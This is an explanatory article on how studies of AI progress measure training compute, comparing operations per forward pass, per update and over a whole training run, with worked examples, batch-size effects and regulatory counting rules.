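# Choosing a compute measure for studies of deep learning progress: computation per update or total training operations

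## What is counted when a study measures training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce a machine-learning model. People who study the pace of AI progress rely on it heavily, mostly because they can measure it. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI argued that better algorithms and data also drive progress but are difficult to track, whereas compute is fairly easy to quantify. They also argued for looking at the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because compute per model is most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

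A researcher can count the operations in one run of the network, in one update of it, or in the entire training run. A researcher who lacks the details for any of these can multiply the processors' rated speed by the time they ran, which gives the hardware burden. For a single model, the largest of these figures can be more than ten billion times the smallest. This ratio varies between models because some developers enlarge the network, some train it for longer, and many do both. The estimated benefit of more compute therefore depends partly on which figure the researcher uses.

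### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In a forward pass, the network takes an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, and computes its output one layer at a time, from first to last. Using a finished model involves only forward passes.

Nearly all the computation in a forward pass is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results to running totals. The multiplication and the addition each count as one operation, so a "multiply-add" counts as two. An operation is usually called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, while FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second. Researchers normally report the number of operations in a forward pass per image for image models and per token (a word or a fragment of one) for language models.

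To train a network, the developer compares its output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further off the output is. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and finds, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these sensitivities are called the gradient.

*Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) describes two calculations that each layer needs in the backward pass. One gives the gradient for the layer's weights, which is used to update them. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the backward pass needs to continue to the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, and the two passes together take about three times as many.

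Nearly every estimate of training compute uses that factor of three. Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021), writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, derived the ratio of backward to forward operations from the equations and then checked it with a profiler, a program that counts operations as they happen. The ratio can fall anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1. It drops towards 1:1 when most of the computation is in the first layer, because that layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to. For deep networks trained on large batches, now the normal case, it is close to 2:1, which gives the factor of three. They report that their profiler miscounted some operations, but theory and measurement agree well enough that few people dispute the factor.

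Developers usually run a batch of examples through the network, forward and backward, add up the gradients, and then change all the weights once. That change is an update, or training step. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. With 1.2 million pictures and batches of 256, an epoch takes about 4,700 updates, and ninety epochs take about 420,000.

### From one pass to the whole run

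With that vocabulary, the link between the different counts is a single line of multiplication:

**total training operations = per-pass operations × 3 × batch size × number of updates**

Per-pass operations are the operations in one forward pass on one example or token. Multiplying their number by three includes the backward pass. Multiplying the result by the batch size gives the number of operations per update, and multiplying that by the number of updates gives the total for the run. If training has several stages, the researcher repeats the calculation for each stage the study includes and adds the results.

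The product of the last two factors, batch size and number of updates, is the number of examples the network processed, counting repeats. This also equals the size of the dataset times the number of epochs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula with epochs and examples, as does the appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study of how fast image classifiers have become more efficient. A researcher can use whichever pair of numbers the developers published.

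Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a network design for machine translation, and it later became the basis of large language models. They trained a base version and a big version. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database, uses the big version as a worked example. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token, each batch holds 25,000 tokens, and training runs for 300,000 updates.

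| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pass, one token | summed over the layers | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| Forward and backward, one token | × 3 | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| Per-update | × 25,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Total training | × 300,000 updates | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports that each training batch held about 25,000 tokens in the source language and another 25,000 in the target language. The batch size in the compute calculation should be 25,000 rather than 50,000, because Epoch AI's per-pass figure already covers both the half of the network that processes the source sentence and the half that generates the translation. Each "token" in the calculation is therefore a pair of one source token and one target token.

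The table rightly leaves out the arithmetic of changing the weights. Vaswani and colleagues used an update rule called Adam, which takes about 18 operations per parameter by Hobbhahn and Sevilla's count. The big model has 213 million parameters, so each change of the weights takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations, less than 0.02% of the 2.3 × 10¹³ for the passes.

The example contains a modest error. The network has attention heads, components that relate the tokens of a sentence to one another. Epoch AI counts each head as taking 64 numbers per token as input, but in the published design every head takes all 1,024. Correcting this raises the per-pass figure to about 4.2 × 10⁸ and the total to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸, a third more.

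OpenAI's own estimate for the same paper is 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and all of these totals agree within that margin. "Attention Is All You Need" itself reports 2.3 × 10¹⁹, but that figure is a different measurement, based on processor speed and training time.

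*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That ceiling is about 14 million times the 2017 total, but the same identity applies at both scales.

### Per-pass and per-update operations

People often confuse per-pass with per-update operations, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Pass" may mean a forward pass alone or a forward and backward pass together, which Epoch AI calls a full pass. "Operations per step" could mean operations per pass or per update. In the Transformer example, the per-update figure is 75,000 times the per-pass figure, because it includes the backward pass (a factor of 3) and the whole batch (a factor of 25,000).

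Operations per pass, operations per update and total operations depend on different decisions. If a developer doubles the batch size and halves the number of updates, operations per update double, but the total is unchanged because the network still processes the same number of examples. Operations per pass are also unchanged, because the network is the same. If the developer instead keeps the batch size fixed and trains for twice as long, the total doubles and the other two counts are unchanged. A researcher who records only operations per update will therefore see growth in the first case, although the total is unchanged, and miss the doubling of the total in the second.

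The choice of measure affects how the two versions of the 2017 Transformer compare. On the same machine, an update took 0.4 seconds for the base model and 1.0 second for the big model. The base model was trained for 100,000 updates and the big model for 300,000. If time is a fair guide to operations here, the big model used 2.5 times as much compute per update and 7.5 times as much in total. On English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while the base model scored 27.3. That 1.1-point gain looks much more efficient when compute is measured per update than when it is measured in total.

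### Reading a return off a line

A progress study compares many models, and for each one the researchers need a compute figure and a measure of performance. They collect published models, often from a database such as the one that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes. That database tracked more than 3,700 models in November 2026.

Studies have traditionally measured performance by the error rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. But good models soon get nearly everything right, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one capability score per model to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Another option is the loss on text at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. As Jared Kaplan of Anthropic points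 out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so anyone who plots it against compute should presumably exclude the compute used for reinforcement learning.

The researchers then plot error against compute with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples, and fit a straight line:

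**log(error) = a − b × log(compute)**

The slope, −b, is the return to compute. With a steeper line, multiplying compute by a given factor removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Some researchers plot the logarithm of 1/error instead, which changes only the sign of the slope. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted such lines to models for photograph classification and other tasks in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*.

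Slopes such as −0.083 are hard to interpret, so researchers commonly convert them to an implied polynomial degree, which is one divided by the size of the slope. In an invented example, one model uses 10¹⁸ operations and gets 20% of its answers wrong, while another uses 4.1 × 10²¹ and gets 10% wrong. The second model uses about 4,096 times as much compute and has half the error rate. The slope is therefore log(½) / log(4,096), which is −1/12, or about −0.083, and the degree is 12.

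The name comes from writing compute as a function of performance. If performance is defined as 1/error, compute grows as performance to the 12th power, so doubling performance takes 2¹² = 4,096 times the compute. At degree 4, it would take only 16 times. At degree 12, ten times the compute would reduce the first model's error from 20% to about 16.5%.

Because the degree is an exponent, small changes in the slope have a large effect on the compute required. Slopes of −0.083 and −0.1 are hard to tell apart on a graph, but changing from the first to the second lowers the degree from 12 to 10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute instead of 4,096 times.

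The choice of compute measure can affect the slope of the fitted line. If a researcher omits the factor of three for every model, all the points shift sideways by the same distance and the slope does not change. If the researcher leaves out the number of updates, and the better models also tended to get more updates, the points on the right move further than those on the left, which changes the slope.

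Forecasters care about the slope because they extrapolate from it. Suppose a model with a 10% error rate costs a million dollars to train. At constant prices and with no better algorithms, reaching 5% would cost about 4 billion dollars if compute grows as the 12th power of the inverse error rate, and about 1 billion if it grows as the 10th. Thompson and colleagues made projections like this for several benchmarks, partly to argue that progress along existing lines would become unaffordable.

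Forecasts of capability can also depend on compute. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scores over time at 0.55 units a year, reaching about 4.4 in October 2028. This method needs no measure of compute but, as they acknowledge, it also leaves out whatever is driving the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include compute in their forecast. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a given success rate. They derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, models would then complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

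The derivation assumes that algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, and Whitfill and colleagues say their experimental support for this assumption is limited. Even if it holds, the forecast needs a growth rate for compute as an input. Using the growth rate of operations per update in a relationship fitted on total operations would give the wrong delay.

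## Counting operations per pass and per update

A researcher can count the operations in a forward pass from the network's design alone. Each connection multiplies an incoming number by a weight and adds the result to a sum, so it takes two operations (one multiply-add). Summing the operations over all layers gives the count for the pass.

### Layer by layer

In a fully connected layer, every input contributes to every output. With N inputs and M outputs there are N × M connections, each with its own weight, so a forward pass takes

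**2 × N × M operations.**

The big Transformer of 2017 has layers that expand 1,024 numbers into 4,096. Each takes about 8.4 million operations per token.

Convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image classifiers, work differently. The layer has a set of small filters, each a block of weights K pixels high, K pixels wide and as deep as the input has channels (three for a colour photograph). The network moves each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and sums the products. For a picture of H × W pixels with C channels, and D filters that move S pixels at a time, the layer takes about

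**2 × H × W × K² × C × D / S² operations.**

The layer has K² × C × D weights whatever the picture's size, so doubling the picture's height and width quadruples the operations without adding parameters. Epoch AI's table has a misprint in its formula for the operation count, with H² × W² where H × W × K² belongs. For 7 × 7 filters on pictures 224 pixels square, the misprint inflates the count by a factor of 1,024.

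An attention layer lets the network combine information from different tokens. Let d be the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, and L the number of tokens in the sequence. For each token, the layer first computes three new sets of d numbers (the query, the key and the value), which takes 6d² operations. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, for 2Ld operations, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values, for another 2Ld. A last matrix multiplication takes 2d². The total per token is

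**8d² + 4Ld operations.**

This count assumes the standard design, in which the attention heads divide the width equally. Only the 8d² term involves parameters. The 4Ld term comes from multiplying tokens' numbers by one another, so it grows with the length of the text and does not show up in a parameter count.

The embedding layer turns each token into an initial vector of d numbers by looking up one row of a table. This lookup takes no arithmetic, even though the table can hold a large share of a small model's parameters.

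### Six operations per parameter per token

A standard Transformer layer consists of an attention layer and two fully connected layers, one that expands the width from d to 4d and one that shrinks it back. The two fully connected layers take 16d² operations per token, which brings the total for the whole layer to 24d² + 4Ld. The layer has 12d² weights, so apart from the 4Ld term, it takes exactly two operations per weight per token.

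The backward pass takes about twice as many, or four per weight. Adding the two passes gives

**training operations per token ≈ 6 × parameters.**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They dropped the attention term because their sequences had only 1,024 tokens. By their count, attention adds a fraction L/(12d) to the forward pass, or about 5% for a model of width 1,600. Their attention term is half of the 4Ld above. This is the right average for a model in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, because on average half the sequence comes before a token.

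The rule is inaccurate for long texts. If we count the full 4Ld operations for attention, attention takes as many operations as everything else once the sequence length reaches six times the model's width. For a model with a width of 2,560, that happens at about 15,000 tokens.

Older networks provide a check on the factor of six. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, profiled the training of several kinds of network, including a recurrent language model that reads text one character at a time and reuses its weights at each step. Training this model took 900 operations per parameter per example. Each example was about 150 characters long, so the model used about six operations per parameter per character.

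The factor of six is too high for the first layer, which needs only two backward operations per weight because it passes no gradient further down. For Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Sevilla built a network with more than 99.9% of its weights in the first layer. On large batches, its ratio of backward to forward operations approached 1:1, so the right multiplier for that network is four.

Very small batches raise the ratio instead, if the update counts as part of the backward pass. The simplest update rule takes two operations per parameter, once per batch. With a batch of one example, this adds as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the ratio becomes 3:1. With Adam, which takes 18 operations per parameter, it would be 11:1. Convolutional networks hardly show this effect because each weight is used in hundreds or thousands of multiplications per image.

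The factor also fails when part of the network is frozen. In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained only the last one or two layers of a network as a baseline for another method. The frozen layers below need no backward pass, so they take two operations per parameter instead of six. The same applies to any fine-tuning that changes only the top layers of a model.

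### Conventions that change the count

Two correct operation counts for the same network can differ, and the simplest reason is that some count a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Hobbhahn compared several software tools on 13 image classifiers and found that three common packages (fvcore, ptflops and pthflops) count it as one, while the profilers count it as two. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, so the three packages give figures about half the size. Kaplan and colleagues describe their forward count as a number of "add-multiply operations", but it already includes a factor of two for the separate multiplication and addition, so a reader who took the phrase literally would double it again.

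For a fully connected network, or a Transformer on short texts, you can tell how the developers counted multiply-adds by comparing the published forward count per token with the number of parameters. If the two are about equal, they counted each multiply-add as one operation. If the forward count is about twice the number of parameters, they counted each as two.

For language models the further choices are whether to include the vocabulary and whether to include attention. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compare three formulas for training operations per token:

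- **6P**, the rule used by Kaplan and colleagues, where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings.
- **6N**, associated with DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which adds 6 × vocabulary size × d.
- **M**, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which starts from 6P and adds 12 × layers × L × d for attention.

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its d numbers by a large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The extra term in 6N counts this work, which M omits, but 6N omits attention. The table applies the formulas to two of the models that Ferbach and colleagues trained, with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The last row adds the terms for scoring and attention to 6P.

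| Training operations per token | 10 layers, 896 wide | 30 layers, 2,560 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 6P | 5.8 × 10⁸ | 1.42 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6N | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 1.49 × 10¹⁰ |
| M | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 1.60 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6P + vocabulary + attention | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 1.68 × 10¹⁰ |

The 6P formula omits almost half of the small model's operations but only about a sixth of the large model's. Because the omitted share shrinks as models grow, switching formulas changes the slope of a fitted line as well as its position.

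The small model has 186 million parameters in total because it stores separate vocabulary tables for input and output. Six times that total is 1.12 × 10⁹, which is close to the last row only because two errors happen to offset each other. The estimate counts six operations for each parameter in the input table, where a lookup takes none, and it omits the operations for attention.

Papers also use the same letter for different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues write N for the parameters outside the embeddings, so their "6N" is the 6P of the table. Ferbach and colleagues use N in their main text for the number of training tokens. A researcher who collects figures from several papers has to look up each definition.

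With longer sequences, the simple rule can underestimate operations by more than a factor of three. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 8,192 tokens and reported the total operations. The reported total is 3.4 times the product of six, the labelled parameter count and the number of tokens for the 125M model, and 1.8 times that product for the 1B model. In the smaller model, attention alone, counted as in M, takes more operations than the rule gives for the whole model. Adding attention closes most of the gap at 1B but not at 125M, where the vocabulary probably accounts for much of the rest.

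### Why parameter count is a poor proxy

Many papers report the number of parameters but not the number of operations. For ordinary Transformers on short texts, the parameter count can stand in for the operation count, because the ratio is fixed at about two operations per parameter per token. In other cases the ratio varies greatly.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla published the code for two small image classifiers. One is fully connected and has 617 million weights. By the formulas above, it takes about 1.2 billion operations per picture. The other is mostly convolutional and has only about 106,000 weights, but it takes about 275 million operations because it reuses weights across the picture. The fully connected network has 5,800 times as many weights but takes only 4.5 times as many operations.

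The same is true of larger networks, to a lesser degree. Hestness and colleagues found that training took 149 operations per parameter per example for a translation model, 481 for a word-level language model and 1,111 for ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. A ResNet could therefore need more than seven times as many operations per example as a translation model with the same number of parameters. Part of this gap comes from what counts as an "example", since a sentence has fewer tokens than a photograph has positions for a filter, which is another reason to state the unit alongside the count.

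Mixture-of-experts models lead to the opposite error because many of their parameters are unused for any given token. A layer in these models contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are the active parameters. Kallusky and colleagues trained a model of this kind with 32 experts, and each token used two of them.

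Suppose each layer of a Transformer has 32 experts, two of them active for each token, and each expert is as large as the usual pair of fully connected layers, with 8d² weights. Attention adds 4d², so the layer has 260d² parameters, of which 20d² are active. Multiplying total parameters by six would overstate the operations by a factor of 13. Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active experts, and Kallusky and colleagues likewise use active parameters when they report training tokens per parameter. The total is still worth recording for estimating memory, because the hardware has to store all the experts.

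### From one pass to one update

Going from a pass to an update takes one more multiplication:

**per-update operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch**

Kaplan and colleagues normally used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens per batch. At that batch size, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per update.

The last factor, batch size, is a problem because developers often choose it to suit their hardware, whereas the number of parameters is a property of the model. When Hestness and colleagues planned how to train a large word-level language model in a reasonable time, they projected that one pass through the data would take more than 4,000 days on one processor with a batch of 128 examples. Spreading the work over 1,024 processors, with 128 examples on each, would cut this to 6.2 days. The batch would grow to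 131,072 examples and the operations per update would grow 1,024-fold, but the model, the data and the operations per pass would stay the same.

Over a wide range of batch sizes, a larger batch does not produce a worse model, so the comparison is fair. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes training one model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000, 512,000, one million and two million tokens, after tuning the size of the weight changes for each. The first three reached losses within 0.001 of each other, and the largest batch was within 0.004. Operations per update differed eightfold between the smallest and largest batches, although both runs used the same total number of operations and produced nearly identical models.

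Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested a wider range of batch sizes with a 610-million-parameter model. Every run used the same number of tokens, and so essentially the same total operations. They tuned weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, separately for each batch size.

| Batch size (sequences) | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 63 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 |
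| 1,008 | 2.592 |
| 4,032 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.891 |

Raising the batch size from 63 to 1,008 sequences increases operations per update 16-fold but changes the loss by about 1%, so the batch size can be chosen almost freely within that range. Above 1,008 sequences, the loss gets much worse.

### The critical batch size

The limit exists because a batch gives only an estimate of the gradient. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each update considerably more useful. Once the batch is large enough for an accurate estimate, doubling it again doubles the computation but barely changes the update.

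McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. To reach a chosen level of performance, a developer needs at least some minimum number of updates, even with enormous batches, and at least some minimum number of examples, even with tiny ones. In between, the two trade off:

**(updates / minimum updates − 1) × (examples / minimum examples − 1) = 1**

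They define the critical batch size as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. Since examples equal updates times batch size, the formula rearranges to

**examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)**

**updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)**

For a given network, total training operations are proportional to the number of examples processed, so one can calculate how the total changes when a developer doubles the batch size and trains to the same performance.

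| Batch size relative to critical | Examples relative to minimum | Updates relative to minimum | Effect of doubling the batch on total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | +9% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +50% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | +91% |

Doubling the batch size doubles the operations per update in every row, but total training operations barely change at the top of the table and nearly double at the bottom. Readers cannot tell from a per-update figure which row a model belongs to.

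McCandlish and colleagues also proposed predicting the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. Across eight tasks, their method predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude. These sizes ranged from tens of thousands of images for image classification to millions of time steps for an agent learning to play Dota 2. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". Developers have still used the method in practice, including for GPT-3. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* argues that strong assumptions are needed to justify using gradient noise as a substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly.

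The trade-off formula wrongly implies that smaller batches always need fewer training examples, so that a batch of one example would use the least compute. In the table of losses above, a batch of 63 sequences gave a slightly higher loss than one of 252. Researchers therefore distinguish the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, from the critical batch size, beyond which more parallel work is no longer worthwhile. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) draws the same distinction. Bergsma and colleagues still found that the formula fitted their measurements well except at very small batches.

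Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, avoids the flaw by modelling the loss as a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates. With a fixed token budget, a larger batch means fewer updates, and the best batch size is intermediate. The largest batch size that wastes no more than 5% of compute is roughly four times the smallest. Two equally competent developers could therefore report per-update figures that differ fourfold for the same model and almost the same total compute.

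### How the batch grows with the data

The critical batch size is not constant, which makes it harder to correct for, and researchers have changed their minds about what determines it. Kaplan and colleagues tied it to the loss, with larger batches becoming useful as the model improved, and put it at one to two million tokens for their largest models at the end of training. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to separate the effects of model size and data size. They found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly on model size. Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion for both the critical and the optimal batch size.

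For a model with 302 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues fitted

**critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47**

in tokens. They use a stricter definition than McCandlish and colleagues, placing the critical point where training needs 20% more data than the minimum instead of 100% more. By this formula, the critical batch is about 390,000 tokens for a run on one billion tokens and about 10 million for a run on a trillion.

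Developers use this formula in practice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) set the batch size by taking the formula's value, subtracting 20% for safety and rounding down to a power of two. Across its runs, which ranged from one billion to 152 billion tokens, this method raises the batch size from about 262,000 to about 2.1 million tokens. Training on 152 times as much data therefore uses batches 8 times as large and 19 times as many updates.

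If developers follow such a rule, operations per update grow in proportion to model size but only with about the square root of the amount of training data, whereas total operations grow in proportion to both. A historical series of per-update figures therefore reflects only part of the growth in training data, through the batch size. How much it reflects is uncertain. Schaipp's comparison of published rules for the optimal batch size has exponents from 0.38 to 0.69, where 0 would mean that the series reflects none of the growth in data and 1 that it reflects all of it.

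No single rule applies to every kind of model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, showed that the critical batch size is much larger with Adam than with plain gradient descent. The critical batch size also depends on the measure of success. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which studies models that predict what users will do next, puts it at about 570 examples when the target is a given loss, but only about a third of that for measures that reward ranking the right item near the top of a list.

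### What these counts are good for

Operations per pass are suited to comparing architectures because they depend only on the network's design and input size. Two research groups with different hardware and training schedules can therefore compare their designs directly if they use the same image size or sequence length.

They are also the natural measure of the compute needed to run a model. Using a finished model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, plus attention, however long it was trained. Suppose one model is trained on a certain amount of text, and another half its size is trained on twice as much. By the rule of six, both take the same total number of training operations, but the second takes half as many operations each time someone uses it. Bergsma and colleagues note that training on about 20 tokens per parameter usually takes the least compute to reach a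 given loss, and that training on more makes the model more efficient to use.

Per-update operations matter to people who plan hardware because they determine how much work processors can share before they must combine their results. Updates must happen one after another, since each starts from the weights the previous one produced. The minimum number of updates in McCandlish and colleagues' formula therefore sets a minimum training time that adding processors cannot remove. If a model needs at least 100,000 updates and communication between processors takes one second per update, training lasts at least 28 hours. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, a summary of Zhang and colleagues' work, presents larger batches as a practical response to such delays, so the critical batch size is a practical limit on speed.

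Laskin and colleagues used total operations to measure cost and sequential operations, those that have to wait for one another, to measure time. They assumed that all the examples in a batch run in parallel. Their method trains each part of a network on its own objective, so the parts can run in parallel too. To reach some targets, it needed up to ten times fewer sequential operations for a simple fully connected network and about two times fewer for a small Transformer. When they ignored time, ordinary training usually gave the better model.

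## Counting total operations over a training run

To calculate total operations from the operations in one update, a researcher needs the number of updates in each stage of training. Language models are usually pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The batch size and the length of the examples can change between stages, so the researcher needs to count each stage's operations separately.

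### The sum over stages

Thompson and colleagues write the total as a sum over pretraining, training and fine-tuning:

**total training operations = sum over stages of (epochs × passes per epoch × operations per pass)**

A pass here must include both the forward and backward computation, because counting only the forward computation gives a third of the true total. A pass can cover one example or a whole batch, as long as the passes per epoch and the operations per pass use the same definition.

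Leaving out the number of epochs can cause a large undercount. The European Commission (2025), in its guidance on counting compute under the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a 2.6-billion-parameter language model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one epoch takes about 9.5 × 10²⁰ operations and the whole run takes about 1.6 × 10²³.

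OpenAI worked several such counts by hand for its 2018 study. The easiest was ResNet, because its developers had published the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass: 11.4 billion for a version with about 150 layers. They trained it on 1.2 million images for 128 epochs, so the total is

**11.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁹ operations.**

The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds to operations, and the factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass in addition to the forward pass. OpenAI gives the result as 0.117 petaflop/s-days. The exact product is 0.122, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

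DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, needs a different starting point. It has no fixed dataset and therefore no epochs, because it learns from a changing store of its own recent play. OpenAI started from the number of updates instead: 5 million, each on a batch of 32 examples. The network is tiny. Its first layer takes 1.23 million multiply-adds and the next two take 0.66 million each, for about 2.5 million in all. The total is

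**2.5 × 10⁶ × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10⁶ × 32 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations,**

or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days.

The table recomputes the totals for these two networks and for two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG, from OpenAI's inputs.

| Model | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Examples processed | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2.5 million | 160 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet | 0.75 billion | 108 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
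| VGG | 16 billion | 89 million | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| ResNet | 11.4 billion | 154 million | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ |

Operations per pass and total training operations rank VGG and ResNet in opposite orders. VGG needs 40% more operations per pass than ResNet, but its total is about a fifth smaller because its developers trained it for only 74 epochs.

The DQN count is slightly too low. To learn from an example, DQN has to estimate how well it could score from the next screen. This takes an extra forward pass, so each example requires the work of four forward passes instead of three. DQN also needs a forward pass each time it chooses a move, but one pass adds little to an update on 32 examples. Neither omission takes the estimate outside OpenAI's margin of a factor of two or three. But in reinforcement learning for language models, the operations this kind of count leaves out can outnumber the ones it includes.

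### Deciding what belongs in the total

The formula doesn't specify which runs to include. A developer may start from someone else's model, try hundreds of designs, abandon several runs and train on text generated by a larger model. How much of this computation to count depends on the purpose of the total, and existing rules have different purposes.

Epoch AI keeps its database for research on trends, and Thompson and colleagues wanted to estimate how performance depends on compute. Other counting rules are meant for regulators. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers can check whether they have crossed such thresholds. California's SB 53 sets its threshold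 at 10²⁶. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for such laws in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They worry mainly that developers will arrange their work to stay under a threshold, so they want to count almost everything upstream of the finished system.

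If a researcher counts only the new training, a model that starts from someone else's pretrained network appears to have used very little compute. Epoch AI includes the compute of pretrained base models in the total, and the Commission does the same when a developer merges existing models or starts training from their weights. Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets free of charge, partly because records of how they were made are often poor, and partly because anyone can use them, so they provide a "zero-effort capability floor". They suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released within about the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and leave its compute out of the count. The exemption makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what one company added, but not for a study of the return to compute,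 because the finished model's performance depends on all of its training, no matter who did it.

Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so users can include it or leave it out. Thompson and colleagues, the Commission and SB 53 all include it. Casper and colleagues would too, except when the fine-tuning is only meant to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because they don't want to give developers a reason to skimp on safety. That concern doesn't apply to a progress study, which should simply include fine-tuning compute whenever it uses the fine-tuned model's benchmark score.

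Some developers use architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. OpenAI's count for one such search covers 12,800 networks, each trained for 50 epochs on 50,000 images, at 10 billion multiply-adds per pass. The search took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 22 petaflop/s-days, which is 12,800 times the roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train one of the networks. Thompson and colleagues report that some researchers want to leave such searches out because a better design reduces the computation needed to run the model afterwards. They agree that it does, but count the search because it is still part of the initial computation for training. Counting it is reasonable for the first model to use a design, but harder to defend for later models whose developers copied the design from a paper.

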